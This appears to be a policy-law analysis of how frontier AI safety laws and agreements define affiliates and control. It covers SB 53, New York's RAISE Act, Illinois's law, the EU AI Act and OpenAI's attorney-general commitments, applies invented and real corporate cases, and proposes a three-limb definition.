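A ruling for Intel would give only limited support to a safety agreement meant to bind a sister company. The licence would stop VLSI from enforcing its patents against Intel but would not require VLSI to do anything. A safety agreement would require the sister company to spend money and staff time on testing, and a court would probably be more reluctant to impose that on a company that never agreed to it.

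If the developer promises, as in the earlier joint-venture example, to withhold its weights, staff and computing power from an affiliate until that affiliate signs, the other side doesn't have to depend on the answer. That promise would not help against a sister company like Fir if Fir raised its own money and trained its own models from the start, because Fir would need nothing from Elm.

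## How current AI safety laws and agreements define affiliates

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a safety law for developers of the most advanced AI models. All three laws define affiliates by control, in the same words, and set no ownership percentage. They use the term only to measure a developer's size, and the duties fall on whoever trained the model. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general, by contrast, gives a safety committee oversight of OpenAI's "controlled affiliates", but does not define that phrase.

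### Who has duties under SB 53

California's SB 53 defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries, but it does not define control. A court would probably look to SEC Rule 405, which has similar wording and defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies.

The law applies to a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

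The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and gave smaller developers a less demanding report to publish. Affiliates therefore matter more. A frontier developer with $200 million in revenue would have counted as large on its own under the earlier bill, but now it counts as large only if its affiliates bring the total above $500 million.

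### A company with no revenue

Suppose Maple, a new company with no revenue, trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Oak, an AI developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, owns 30 percent of Maple. Maple is a frontier developer because it trained the model, regardless of who owns it. If Oak controls Maple, their combined revenue is $20 billion, forty times the limit. If neither Oak nor any other company with revenue controls Maple, the combined revenue is zero.

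| Maple's duty under SB 53 | Oak does not control Maple | Oak controls Maple |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about a new model by the time of release, including its intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they threaten imminent death or serious injury | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
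| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | Yes | Yes |
| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them | No | Yes |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using its models internally | No | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous way to report concerns inside the company | No | Yes |

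Only the duties in the lower half of the table require Maple to assess whether its model is dangerous. They depend entirely on whether Oak has control, which a 30 percent stake does not settle. As with Alder's stake in Birch, much depends on who holds the other shares. The law firm Steptoe, in *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, reads a developer's affiliates as "potentially including major investors", but the statute does not specify how large an investor must be.

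Even if Oak controls Maple, Maple has to write and follow the framework. Oak might have its own duties if it "initiated the training", for example by ordering Maple to build the model and paying for the computing power. The statute leaves open whether ordering another company to train a model counts as initiating the training.

Revenue is also a poor measure of a new company's financial resources. Maple could have raised $5 billion from investors and still have no revenue. The affiliate clause corrects for this only when one high-earning business controls the company. If five such businesses each own a fifth of Maple and none has control, Maple does not count as a large developer.

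The Legislature could have counted each shareholder's revenue in proportion to its stake. Oak's 30 percent stake would then add $6 billion to Maple's total, and nobody would need to decide who controls Maple. But any stake above 2.5 percent would also put Maple over the $500 million threshold, because 2.5 percent of Oak's $20 billion revenue is $500 million. A proportional count would need a minimum stake, perhaps 20 percent, to exclude small passive investments.

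*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's online copy of the law, includes a section requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to these definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check the answer. For a company like Maple, the control test does badly on all three, and a rebuttable presumption of control at 25 percent would do better.

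The department can only recommend changes to the definition of a covered developer. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, an earlier version of the bill let the attorney general adjust it by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power. California would have to pass another law to cover a company that the definition misses.

### Computing power and transferred weights

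SB 53 adds affiliates' revenue together but has no similar wording for computing power. Suppose Oak trains a model with 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations and passes the weights to its affiliate Maple, which continues the training with another 0.6 × 10²⁶. Training the finished model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the threshold, but neither company used that many.

California's definition of a frontier model addresses part of this problem. It counts the original training run together with later changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", so the finished model probably qualifies. But a frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold, and Maple has used only about half. A court might read the two definitions together and hold that Maple is covered, but the text also supports the opposite answer. The California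 Legislature could remove the doubt by adding "together with its affiliates" to the computing test.

The same doubt applies to a partner that licenses a finished model. If Oak trained the model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and Maple adds only 0.1 × 10²⁶, Maple may have no duties when it releases its version, not even the basic ones in the table. Finding that Oak controls Maple would not change this, because affiliation only affects whether a company that is already a frontier developer counts as a large one.

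Oak may also be able to hand over the weights without publishing anything. It must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a new model, which means making the model available to a third party. The definition excludes access given for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model, so it probably excludes a transfer to Maple for further training. The definition also doesn't specify whether an affiliate counts as a third party. A large developer's framework must describe how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer, but a licence to a partner authorizes the transfer.

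### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the computing-power test for large developers with a revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Under a computing-power test, neither Maple's lack of revenue nor whether Oak controlled it would have mattered. The change made compliance easier for companies that operate in both states, but it also gave New York's law the weakness of the California test.

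Illinois followed with SB 315, which its governor signed on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois delays some duties for a year. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copy California's definition of an affiliate and its $500 million threshold, but they differ from California's law on several points that affect related companies.

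| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Person" includes a joint venture and a group acting in concert | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must disclose their main owners | No | Yes, at least every two years | Yes, at least every year |
| Large developers must have an independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |

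The broader definition of a person helps in two situations that California's definitions do not address. A joint venture that trains a frontier model has at least the basic duties itself, even if no single owner controls it. A group acting in concert can also count as one person, so a court could treat Oak and Maple as a single developer if they agree to divide a training run. The same wording could cover founders who control two companies only by acting together.

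Illinois also defines a frontier developer more simply, as someone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", without referring to how much power that person "has used". This makes it somewhat easier to argue that the definition covers a partner that finishes a model another company began.

#### Disclosure of owners

A large developer in New York must file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. If the developer is privately held, it must list everyone who owns 5 percent or more, or has done so in the past five years. Listing past owners would help the office trace a founder or parent company that has recently sold its shares. A publicly traded developer lists only owners of 50 percent or more, so a shareholder with 30 percent would not appear.

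These ownership thresholds determine what a developer must disclose, not who counts as an affiliate. Maple would have to list Oak as an owner, but Oak would not have to list its stake in Maple. Maple files a statement only if it is a large developer. If it decides that Oak does not control it, Maple files nothing, and the office may never learn about the 30 percent stake that made control hard to determine.

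The New York State Legislature gave the office power to make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could probably use that power to make large developers list every company in which they own at least 5 percent or to which they have licensed model weights. Every frontier developer that relies on being under the $500 million revenue threshold could also disclose its main shareholders.

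Developers must file again when "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". That covers a sale of the model to a new company, but a licence normally leaves ownership with the developer.

#### Audits and penalties

Illinois requires each large developer to hire an outside auditor every year, and neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The Illinois General Assembly defined "affiliate" but did not extend this bar to affiliates. If a company that controlled a developer also owned part of an auditing firm, the bar would not clearly stop that firm from auditing the developer. The auditor's report must disclose conflicts of interest among the people who did the audit, which may reveal such a link but does not forbid it.

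The revenue test also affects enforcement, because New York's penalty section names only large developers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from them for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If Oak does not control Maple, Maple must still report a serious incident within 72 hours, but the law's penalty section would not cover a failure to do so. The engrossed version of Illinois's bill, which preceded the enacted text, set the same maximum penalties and also applied them only to large developers. Neither New York's law nor that version of the Illinois bill lets private citizens sue over a violation.

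A $1 million penalty equals about 26 minutes of Oak's revenue. Penalties this small give a developer little reason to rearrange its ownership, so a lack of evasion under these laws would be weak evidence that the affiliate definition works. The Illinois audit gives companies more reason to avoid being classified as large, because the cost recurs every year and outsiders see the company's unredacted safety records.

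### The EU's definition of a provider

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places most duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". A provider develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The definition does not mention shares or control. If Oak paid Maple to build a model and then sold it under Oak's name, Oak would be the provider. SB 53 leaves this question about commissioned training open. If Maple sold the model under its own name, Maple would be the provider even if Oak owned nearly all of Maple.

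The heavier EU duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks, do not depend on revenue. The Act presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company like Maple would therefore have those duties as soon as it sold its model in Europe, regardless of who its shareholders were. This is close to a work-based test, but it depends on a product reaching the market, so it fits less well when a company keeps a powerful model for its own research.

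### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it reorganised its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter also sets out a public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, reviewed the plan and obtained commitments before agreeing not to object.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is between the attorney general and the nonprofit OpenAI, Inc. It uses "OpenAI" to mean the nonprofit "together with its subsidiaries", but doesn't define a subsidiary. The nonprofit's Class N shares give it the sole power to appoint the directors of the public benefit corporation (PBC), so the PBC is a subsidiary under any test based on votes or control. Under a test of total equity, its status would depend on how much of the PBC's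 stock the nonprofit owned.

The nonprofit's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can require safeguards and stop the release of a model. The memorandum gives the committee oversight of model development and deployment at "the Corporation and its controlled affiliates". The memorandum quotes that phrase from a resolution the board adopted in September 2024 and does not define it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed the restructuring, has asked OpenAI to publish the resolution, which might contain a definition.

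"Controlled affiliates" is narrower than the state laws' term "affiliates." It covers companies that the nonprofit controls, directly or through the PBC, but not a company that only shares an investor with OpenAI. A partner in which the PBC holds a minority stake is covered only if the PBC controls it in fact. The memorandum does not specify whether a veto is enough for control, and CFIUS and Rule 405 would treat that question differently.

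The resolution also predates the PBC by a year, but the *Ellington* rule on later affiliates probably would not exclude the PBC. The memorandum sends disputes to a California court, describes the committee's authority as continuing, and provides for a separate contract giving the committee an approval right over the PBC's safety and security actions. No such contract would cover a research company that OpenAI forms later unless OpenAI made one, so the committee's authority over that company would depend on the undefined phrase.

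#### The committee's power over transfers

The approval right may protect the work better than the affiliate wording does. If the PBC decided to license unreleased weights to an independent company, the recipient would not be a controlled affiliate, but the decision would still be the PBC's action. The committee could refuse approval or first require the recipient to agree to safety tests, if the licence counts as a safety and security matter. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not publicly explained how it interprets that phrase.

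There is some evidence that the committee uses its authority. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model. His testimony concerned models that OpenAI was preparing to release, so it does not show how the committee would treat a transfer to another company. The campaign group also found no public evidence that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. Without such staff, part-time board members would struggle to track licences and new companies.

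The memorandum's other protections cover changes in ownership better than transfers of work. The nonprofit must approve any sale of material assets of the PBC and its subsidiaries, but a licence probably does not count as a sale. The nonprofit must also give the California Attorney General 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control of the PBC or to the loss of its own sole right to appoint directors. Forming a new research company or sending model weights to a partner is not among the events that require notice.

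If the nonprofit gave up its Class N shares, the PBC might stop being a controlled affiliate. The committee would then depend on its contract with the PBC. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that this contract would remain in force after a stock market listing.

#### Delaware's version

Delaware's attorney general set similar conditions in a separate Statement of No Objection. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes them and describes the committee's oversight as covering "OpenAI and its controlled affiliates", again without a definition. The California wording is slightly different. "The Corporation" in the quoted resolution is the nonprofit alone, so "controlled affiliates" has to include its subsidiaries. If "OpenAI" in the Delaware wording already includes the subsidiaries, "controlled affiliates" ought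 to cover something more, such as a company that OpenAI runs by contract without owning it.

The two states also describe the directors' safety duty differently, and this difference could matter more. Both require the PBC's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security issues. California's memorandum refers to issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", while Delaware's summary adds "and its technology". The added words could cover a decision about weights that another company holds, but they would bind only the PBC's directors and give them no authority over that company. Delaware's summary is also a press release, which is weaker evidence of the condition's exact scope than the statement it summarizes.

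### Scope in developers' own frameworks

The three state laws require each large developer to publish a framework that applies to its own frontier models. They list ten topics that the framework must address, including risk thresholds, outside evaluation, cybersecurity and internal governance. None of the ten requires the developer to name the companies in its group that must follow the framework, or to explain what happens when it gives model weights to a partner.

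OpenAI has two such documents, the Preparedness Framework and the Frontier Governance Framework. Not For Private Gain reports that the first dates from April 2025 and does not reflect the division between the nonprofit and the PBC. OpenAI published the second in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that helps providers show they meet the AI Act's requirements.

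The group considers the newer document weaker, partly because it mostly applies to models released outside the company, while the older one also applies to models used internally. If that description is right, OpenAI's duties could depend on whether an affiliate counts as part of the company. Suppose OpenAI gave an unreleased model to a jointly owned research company. OpenAI might treat this as internal use, which the newer document mostly leaves out, or as outside access, which the older document's rules for internal models would not cover. Naming the companies that each document binds would prevent this ambiguity.

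A developer's framework can also create duties that the statutes don't impose. The New York State Legislature made it a violation for a large developer to break its own framework, and according to Not For Private Gain, SB 53 does the same. A developer could therefore promise in its framework not to send weights to any company that hasn't agreed to equivalent testing, and the attorney general could enforce that promise regardless of who owned the recipient. But the developer can later remove the promise if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

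## The tests applied to a minority-owned partner, a joint venture and a new company

In each of the three invented cases below, a developer must test its AI models before release, and another company trains its own AI models.

- **Partner:** The developer holds 19.9 percent of the votes and 30 percent of the total equity. It appoints one of seven directors and can veto the dismissal of the chief executive. It also sells the partner computing power that makes up 40 percent of the partner's annual costs.
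- **Venture:** The developer and another business each own half, and major decisions need the consent of both.
- **New company:** The developer owns no shares. The company employs 80 of the developer's former researchers and builds on the developer's weights under a licence. Its founder holds 60 percent of the votes.

The table lists the new company twice because the result can change if the founder also controls the developer. The 50 percent rule uses OFAC's wording, "50 percent or more". The CFIUS column applies that committee's definition of control regardless of whether anyone is foreign.

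| Is the company the developer's affiliate? | 50 percent rule | Rule 405 | CFIUS-style control | Banking tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | No | Probably | Probably | Presumed |
| Venture | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| New company, founder does not control the developer | No | No, unless the licence lets the developer direct it | No, unless the licence lets the developer decide important matters | No, unless the licence amounts to a management agreement |
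| New company, founder controls both | No, if only the developer's own stake counts | Yes | Yes, if the rule includes common control | Yes, if an individual can count as the controller |

### The partner

The 50 percent rule misses the partner whether it counts votes or total equity, and it ignores the developer's other ties.

The developer probably controls the partner under Rule 405. Its stake is almost twice the 10 percent that lawyers treat as a warning sign, it has a seat on the board, and the partner relies on it for computing power. But if one other shareholder held 60 percent of the votes, the developer could argue convincingly that it had no power to direct the partner.

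The veto matters most under the CFIUS definition, which lists the dismissal of officers among a company's important matters. Without the veto, the developer would closely resemble the investor in CFIUS's example who has 13 percent, one of seven directors and no control. CFIUS's example of a veto over dismissals also included other vetoes, so the result is only probable.

The banking rules presume control for two reasons. First, they presume it when an investor with at least 15 percent of the votes has dealings worth 2 percent or more of the company's expenses, and here the dealings are worth 40 percent. Second, the veto is a restrictive contractual right. The board seat and the total equity are both within the limits.

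The developer could escape both presumptions by swapping most of its voting shares for non-voting ones. With 4.9 percent of the votes and the same 30 percent of total equity, it would fall below the 5 percent voting threshold at which the limits on dealings and vetoes begin. It would still supply the computing power and could protect the chief executive from dismissal. A drafter who borrows the banking tiers for an AI safety rule should apply those limits to anyone with 5 percent of either the votes or the total equity.

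### The venture

In a joint venture split equally between two owners, each owner's stake meets the 50 percent rule and the Bank Holding Company Act's 25 percent test, and their vetoes give both owners control under the CFIUS definition.

Rule 405 gives the least certain answer, because it leaves open whether the power to block decisions is enough for control. A court could find that both owners have control or that neither does. If it found that neither does, a safety obligation covering the developer's affiliates would not apply to a company the developer half owns.

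### The new company

If the founder has no control over the developer, the new company is outside all four tests unless the licence gives the developer unusual powers. The 80 researchers make no difference, because none of the tests counts former employees by themselves. The banking rules do count recent employees who sit on the board once the developer holds 5 percent of the votes.

If the founder also holds a majority of the developer's votes, the two companies are under common control, and Rule 405 covers the new one. A drafter who borrows the CFIUS or banking definition should state that common control counts and that the controller can be an individual. The Bank Holding Company Act defines control as something one company has over another. The 50 percent rule would cover the new company only if the obligation named the founder as well as the developer, or counted the founder's shares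 as the developer's.

As in the earlier example of Elm and Fir, Rule 405 would no longer cover the new company if the founder sold enough of the developer's shares, even though the researchers and the weights would not move.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's deployment companies

OpenAI and Anthropic formed companies with outside investors in May 2026 that help businesses use existing AI models. The published accounts do not describe either company as training frontier models or allege that either developer was trying to avoid a safety duty. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic partner with private equity*, the developers wanted to sell more to midsized companies, and Anthropic's own team could support only a limited number of customers.

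OpenAI (2026) describes its Deployment Company as "majority-owned and controlled by OpenAI". It has 19 outside partners, including investment firms and consultancies, and more than $4 billion in initial investment. OpenAI calls it both a "standalone business unit" and an extension of OpenAI.

On that description, the Deployment Company is OpenAI's affiliate under all four tests. Only a definition limited to wholly owned subsidiaries, like the one in PetSmart's loan agreements, would exclude it. OpenAI would also find it hard to deny that the company is one of the "controlled affiliates" its nonprofit's safety committee oversees, since OpenAI says it controls the company.

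Anthropic's case is harder to classify. It formed its enterprise AI services company with the investment firms Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs. The joint announcement, published by Blackstone (2026), calls the company a "standalone entity" with Anthropic engineering staff embedded in its team. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) adds that these engineers will help build systems for customers and support them over the long term.

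*Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* (Small, 2026) repeats The Wall Street Journal's figures for how much money each founding partner put in. The last two columns show what each partner would hold if votes were proportional to money contributed, but neither company's announcement confirms that they are.

| Investor | Reported investment | Share of $1.5 billion | At least 50 percent? |
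|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $300 million | 20% | No |
| Blackstone | About $300 million | 20% | No |
| Hellman & Friedman | About $300 million | 20% | No |
| Goldman Sachs | $150 million | 10% | No |
| Others (the remainder) | About $450 million | 30% | No |

With 20 percent of the votes, Anthropic would be in the highest tier of the Federal Reserve's rules. In that tier, the rules would presume control if the new company spent 2 percent or more of its budget on Anthropic's products, or if one of its senior managers also worked for Anthropic. Both are plausible for a business built around Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Under Rule 405 and the CFIUS definition, whether Anthropic controlled the company would depend on board seats and vetoes that the partners have not made public.

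The embedded engineers are weak evidence that Anthropic controls the company. They give Anthropic close knowledge of the company's work, but an engineer who builds a billing tool for a hospital does not direct the company's policies. The word "standalone" is equally weak evidence of independence, since OpenAI uses it for a company it says it controls.

### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI have the best-documented partnership between a large technology company and an AI developer. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) sets out the UK merger regulator's decision on whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI.

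UK merger law recognises three levels of control. A company with material influence can affect another's policy, for instance by vetoing proposals. A company with de facto control can determine that policy, even without a majority of the votes. The highest level is a controlling interest, which gives full legal control. The Authority found "no 'bright line'" between material influence and de facto control.

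Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI. It could not appoint a director, and its formal rights were mostly the usual investor protections. But it had long been OpenAI's only supplier of computing power, and it held an exclusive licence to much of OpenAI's technology, though OpenAI could use it too.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman to lead a new research subsidiary. A large majority of OpenAI's staff threatened to follow, and Microsoft publicly offered to hire any who wanted to join. OpenAI reinstated Altman within days. The Authority opened its investigation after these events. It concluded that Microsoft had influenced them but had not driven them, because OpenAI's own executives and staff had also put pressure on the board.

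In March 2025 the Authority decided that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but not de facto control. OpenAI had found other investors, arranged computing power from other suppliers and pursued deals with third parties, sometimes against Microsoft's interests.

The invented partner would probably get the same result under UK law. Its developer can obstruct a change of chief executive and pressure the partner through the supply of computing power, but cannot determine the partner's policy. CFIUS would probably call the same powers control. If a safety rule does not define "control", whoever interprets the rule will therefore decide much of what it covers.

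The investigation also shows how much evidence a control test can require. It took 15 months, and the Authority reviewed internal documents from both companies. OpenAI first told the Authority that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control, but later described potential levers that Microsoft held over five critical inputs. Six weeks before the decision, Microsoft announced that it had given up part of its exclusive right to supply computing power, and the Authority relied on that change.

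When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received 27 percent of the for-profit company and kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, according to Fortune. If Microsoft holds 27 percent of any class of voting shares, it would control OpenAI under the Bank Holding Company Act's 25 percent test, even though OpenAI's nonprofit appoints the directors. An AI safety rule that copied this test would then make Microsoft an affiliate of OpenAI and could extend OpenAI's duties to models that Microsoft develops on its own.

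### The reported GPT-4 test in India

According to Microsoft, the two companies also set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review frontier models before their first release or later deployment. Microsoft lists GPT-4, an OpenAI model, among those it took through this review.

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which found that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance and against OpenAI's advice. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 there and later confirmed it.

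This account is second-hand, and Microsoft reportedly confirmed the use of GPT-4 but not the missing clearance. If the account is right, Microsoft released a model that OpenAI had built, and the joint board did not stop it.

A duty on "OpenAI and its affiliates" would probably not have covered that test. OpenAI could not direct Microsoft, so Microsoft would have been an affiliate only if it controlled OpenAI, and the UK regulator later found that it did not.

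### A partner outside every control test

The same gap appears whenever a developer gives its work to another company and neither controls the other. Suppose a developer licenses its weights to an independent company at a market price, but owns no shares in it, appoints no directors and has no veto. The company trains the next version of the model on its own hardware.

Neither a lower ownership threshold nor a broader control-in-fact test would cover the company, because the developer has no stake in it and no power to direct it. The drafter could count dependence on the developer as control, but once the company has a copy of the weights and its own hardware, it may not depend on the developer at all. Control tests are therefore least useful for a partner that can continue the work alone.

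*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes a rule that would cover some of these companies directly. It would apply to any business that spends more than a set amount a year on advanced AI research and development, with $1 billion as an illustrative figure. Unlike California's $500 million revenue threshold, a spending threshold would cover a well-funded company with no sales.

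Ball and Ramakrishnan anticipate that a developer might divide its spending among several companies, for example by splitting $1.8 billion a year equally among three. They argue that courts and regulators already have tools for this, including veil piercing, labor law's integrated enterprise test and the common-control tests in banking. They add that so few companies work at the frontier that bad-faith evasion would be obvious.

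That reply works well for three companies with the same owner, since a common-control test would add their spending together again. It works less well for a partner with its own investors and a commercial reason to exist, because courts rarely pierce the corporate veil, and do so mainly to remedy abuse, while a common-control test applies only if the same party controls both companies. A partner that starts from finished weights may also be able to produce a dangerous model for far less than $1 billion, because the developer has already paid for most of the training.

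### A definition with three limbs

A definition can close this gap by considering what work a company does as well as who owns and controls it. The illustrative version below covers a company that trains, modifies or releases an advanced AI model and meets any one of three conditions.

1. **Percentage presumption.** The developer, together with anyone who controls it, holds at least 20 percent of the company's votes or 20 percent of its total equity. The company is not covered under this limb if the developer proves that it can neither direct nor block the company's main decisions.
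2. **Control in fact.** The developer controls the company, the company controls the developer, or the same person or group controls both. Control means an existing power, used or unused, to direct a company's management and policies. It also means the power to block its budget, the appointment or dismissal of its chief executive, or its decisions to train and release models. A right that only blocks unsafe releases does not count.
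3. **Work-based test.** Whoever owns it, the company uses unpublished weights or training methods from the developer, or trains models on computing power that the developer supplies on terms it does not offer to ordinary customers. A company also meets this limb if it has hired 25 or more of the developer's research staff in the past two years.

The figures are starting points for negotiation. The percentage presumption counts both votes and total equity because a test of votes alone would not cover the hypothetical partner, with its 19.9 percent voting stake. The presumption counts only stakes that the developer and its controllers hold in other companies. An investor in the developer, as Microsoft is in OpenAI, is covered only if it has control or receives the work.

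The work-based test includes training methods because a developer can hand over valuable things besides weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of an algorithmic secret that would let anyone who obtained it build extremely powerful models. A test limited to weights would miss a developer that gave a partner its unpublished methods and let the partner train a model from scratch.

The duties should also differ by limb. A company that the developer controls should test all its advanced models. A company covered only because it received weights, methods or computing power should have to test only the models it makes with them. If a company is covered only because it hired the developer's researchers, the duty could apply to all the models it starts training during the two years, because the researchers' contributions are hard to separate from the rest of the work.

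A statute can place these duties on the company itself. In a private agreement, the developer would promise to make the companies it controls comply, and to use its votes and vetoes for the same purpose in companies where it can only block decisions. It would also promise not to give its weights, methods or special computing power to anyone who has not agreed to the tests. The developer cannot make a similar promise about its researchers, because they can resign. The agreement could require the developer to report when 25 of them have joined the same company, but only a law could make that company test its models.

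### The same cases under the new definition

The table applies the definition to the invented cases and to the three real relationships.

| Company | Percentage presumption | Control in fact | Work-based test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | Yes, through 30% of equity | Yes, through the veto | Only if its computing power comes on special terms |
| Venture | Yes | Yes, because the developer can block major decisions | If the developer supplies weights, methods, enough researchers or special computing power |
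| New company, founder does not control the developer | No | No | Yes, through the weights and researchers |
| New company, founder controls both | Yes, through the founder's 60% | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's Deployment Company | Yes | Yes | Only if it receives the listed resources |
| Anthropic's services company | Possibly, at about 20% | Unclear without its governance terms | Only if it receives the listed resources |
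| Microsoft, as OpenAI's licensee | No | Unclear | Probably, through its licence |

Only the work-based test covers the new company with a separate founder. Similarly, Microsoft would have to test the models it builds from OpenAI's unpublished technology, but OpenAI's obligation would not cover models Microsoft developed independently unless Microsoft controlled OpenAI.

Meeting a limb of the test does not by itself create a duty. OpenAI's Deployment Company connects OpenAI's models to customers' data and software. As long as it does only that, it has no model of its own to test, and OpenAI remains responsible for the models it supplies. This would change if the Deployment Company began to train or modify advanced models.

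The work-based test would also have applied if OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft in November 2023. The laboratory Microsoft planned for them would have been its own subsidiary, and OpenAI would have owned none of it. An agreement that covered OpenAI's affiliates by ownership or control could have stopped covering most of the people doing the research within a week. A law with the 25-researcher test would have covered the laboratory, even if the staff had brought no weights with them. Microsoft made a smaller move of this kind in March 2024, when it hired some former employees of Inflection, another AI developer, and acquired some of its assets.

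A developer could still look for ways around the definition. For example, a company could hire 24 researchers, or spread its hiring over more than two years. It is also hard to decide how far to trace the developer's contribution. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a model should count as derived from another if the earlier model discovered the architecture, or basic design, that the later one uses. Under the work-based test, the later model could count as derived if the design was unpublished when the company received it, but not if the developer had already published it. A regulator would need access to research records to apply this rule.

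### Passive investors

The percentage presumption will catch some investments that give the developer no influence. Suppose a developer buys 22 percent of the equity in a start-up that trains its own advanced models. The shares are all non-voting, and the developer gets no board seat, veto or supply contract. The start-up would have to test its models under the developer's obligation merely because the developer had invested in it, so it might refuse the investment.

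The developer can rebut the presumption by disclosing the terms of its investment. The rule could accept a standard declaration if the developer has no ties to the start-up beyond its stake. CFIUS's conditions for passive investment would be a good model. Until someone checks the declaration, the start-up might have to submit only a report of its training plans.

The drafter could instead raise the limit on total equity to one-third, as in the banking rules. That would spare more passive investors, and the hypothetical partner would still meet the definition because of the veto. But a developer with 30 percent of the equity and informal influence would no longer have to explain itself.

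The definition is less likely to affect ordinary investment funds. A fund that owns 20 percent of a developer and 20 percent of another AI company does not link the two unless it controls both or the companies share work. Most funds also don't train models, so they have no duties under the definition.

### Co-owners who never agreed

The other owner of the equally owned joint venture may not have signed any safety commitment. It can fairly object that the developer's promise should not determine how a business it half owns spends its money.

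The developer cannot make the joint venture's other owner pay for tests, but it can promise to withhold its consent to a model's release until someone has tested the model. This blocks the release only if both owners must consent to it, so the venture's founding documents should list training and release among the decisions that need both owners. The other owner can still refuse to pay for tests, though the model may then stay unreleased.

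A veto on release is of little use once the venture has sent copies of the weights to the other owner, which can then release the model itself. The developer would therefore have to obtain the other owner's agreement before the venture starts work. For ventures that already exist, the obligation could allow six months to renegotiate and then require the developer to stop supplying weights and computing power. Some ventures would end as a result, and others would never start. A drafter who thinks this drawback is too serious could limit the rule to ventures that train the most capable models.

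### Conflicting safety policies

A joint venture may be an affiliate of two developers with different policies. The stricter policy can govern, as the stricter requirement does under the export-control rule for companies with two listed owners. If one developer requires four weeks of outside testing and the other requires two, the venture can satisfy both by testing for four weeks.

Sometimes the two developers' policies conflict and neither is stricter. For example, one may require full publication of test results, while the other forbids publishing details that could help someone build a weapon. The venture cannot follow both, so the owners should choose one policy for each model before training begins. The law or agreement should set minimum requirements that the chosen policy must meet.

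A joint committee could settle such conflicts, but the reported test in India suggests that a committee needs more than a right to review. The licence for the weights could make the committee's written approval a condition of any public use, including trials. A company that released a model without approval would then breach the licence, and the developer could withhold later versions. The developer might hesitate to do that to its largest investor, so an outside party should also be able to enforce the condition.

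### Ordinary customers

A loosely worded work-based test could cover much of the economy. OpenAI reports that more than one million businesses have adopted its products and its application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to its models. A definition that covered every company "using the developer's models" would give safety-testing duties to banks and hospitals that cannot inspect a model's weights.

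The three-limb definition avoids this in most cases, because it covers only companies that train, modify or release an advanced model. Customers who send requests to a model on the developer's servers do not receive its weights. The word "unpublished" also excludes weights that a developer has released for anyone to download. A customer that adjusts a model slightly through the developer's service is a less clear-cut case, but the definition should exclude it as long as the developer keeps the weights and tests the adjusted version.

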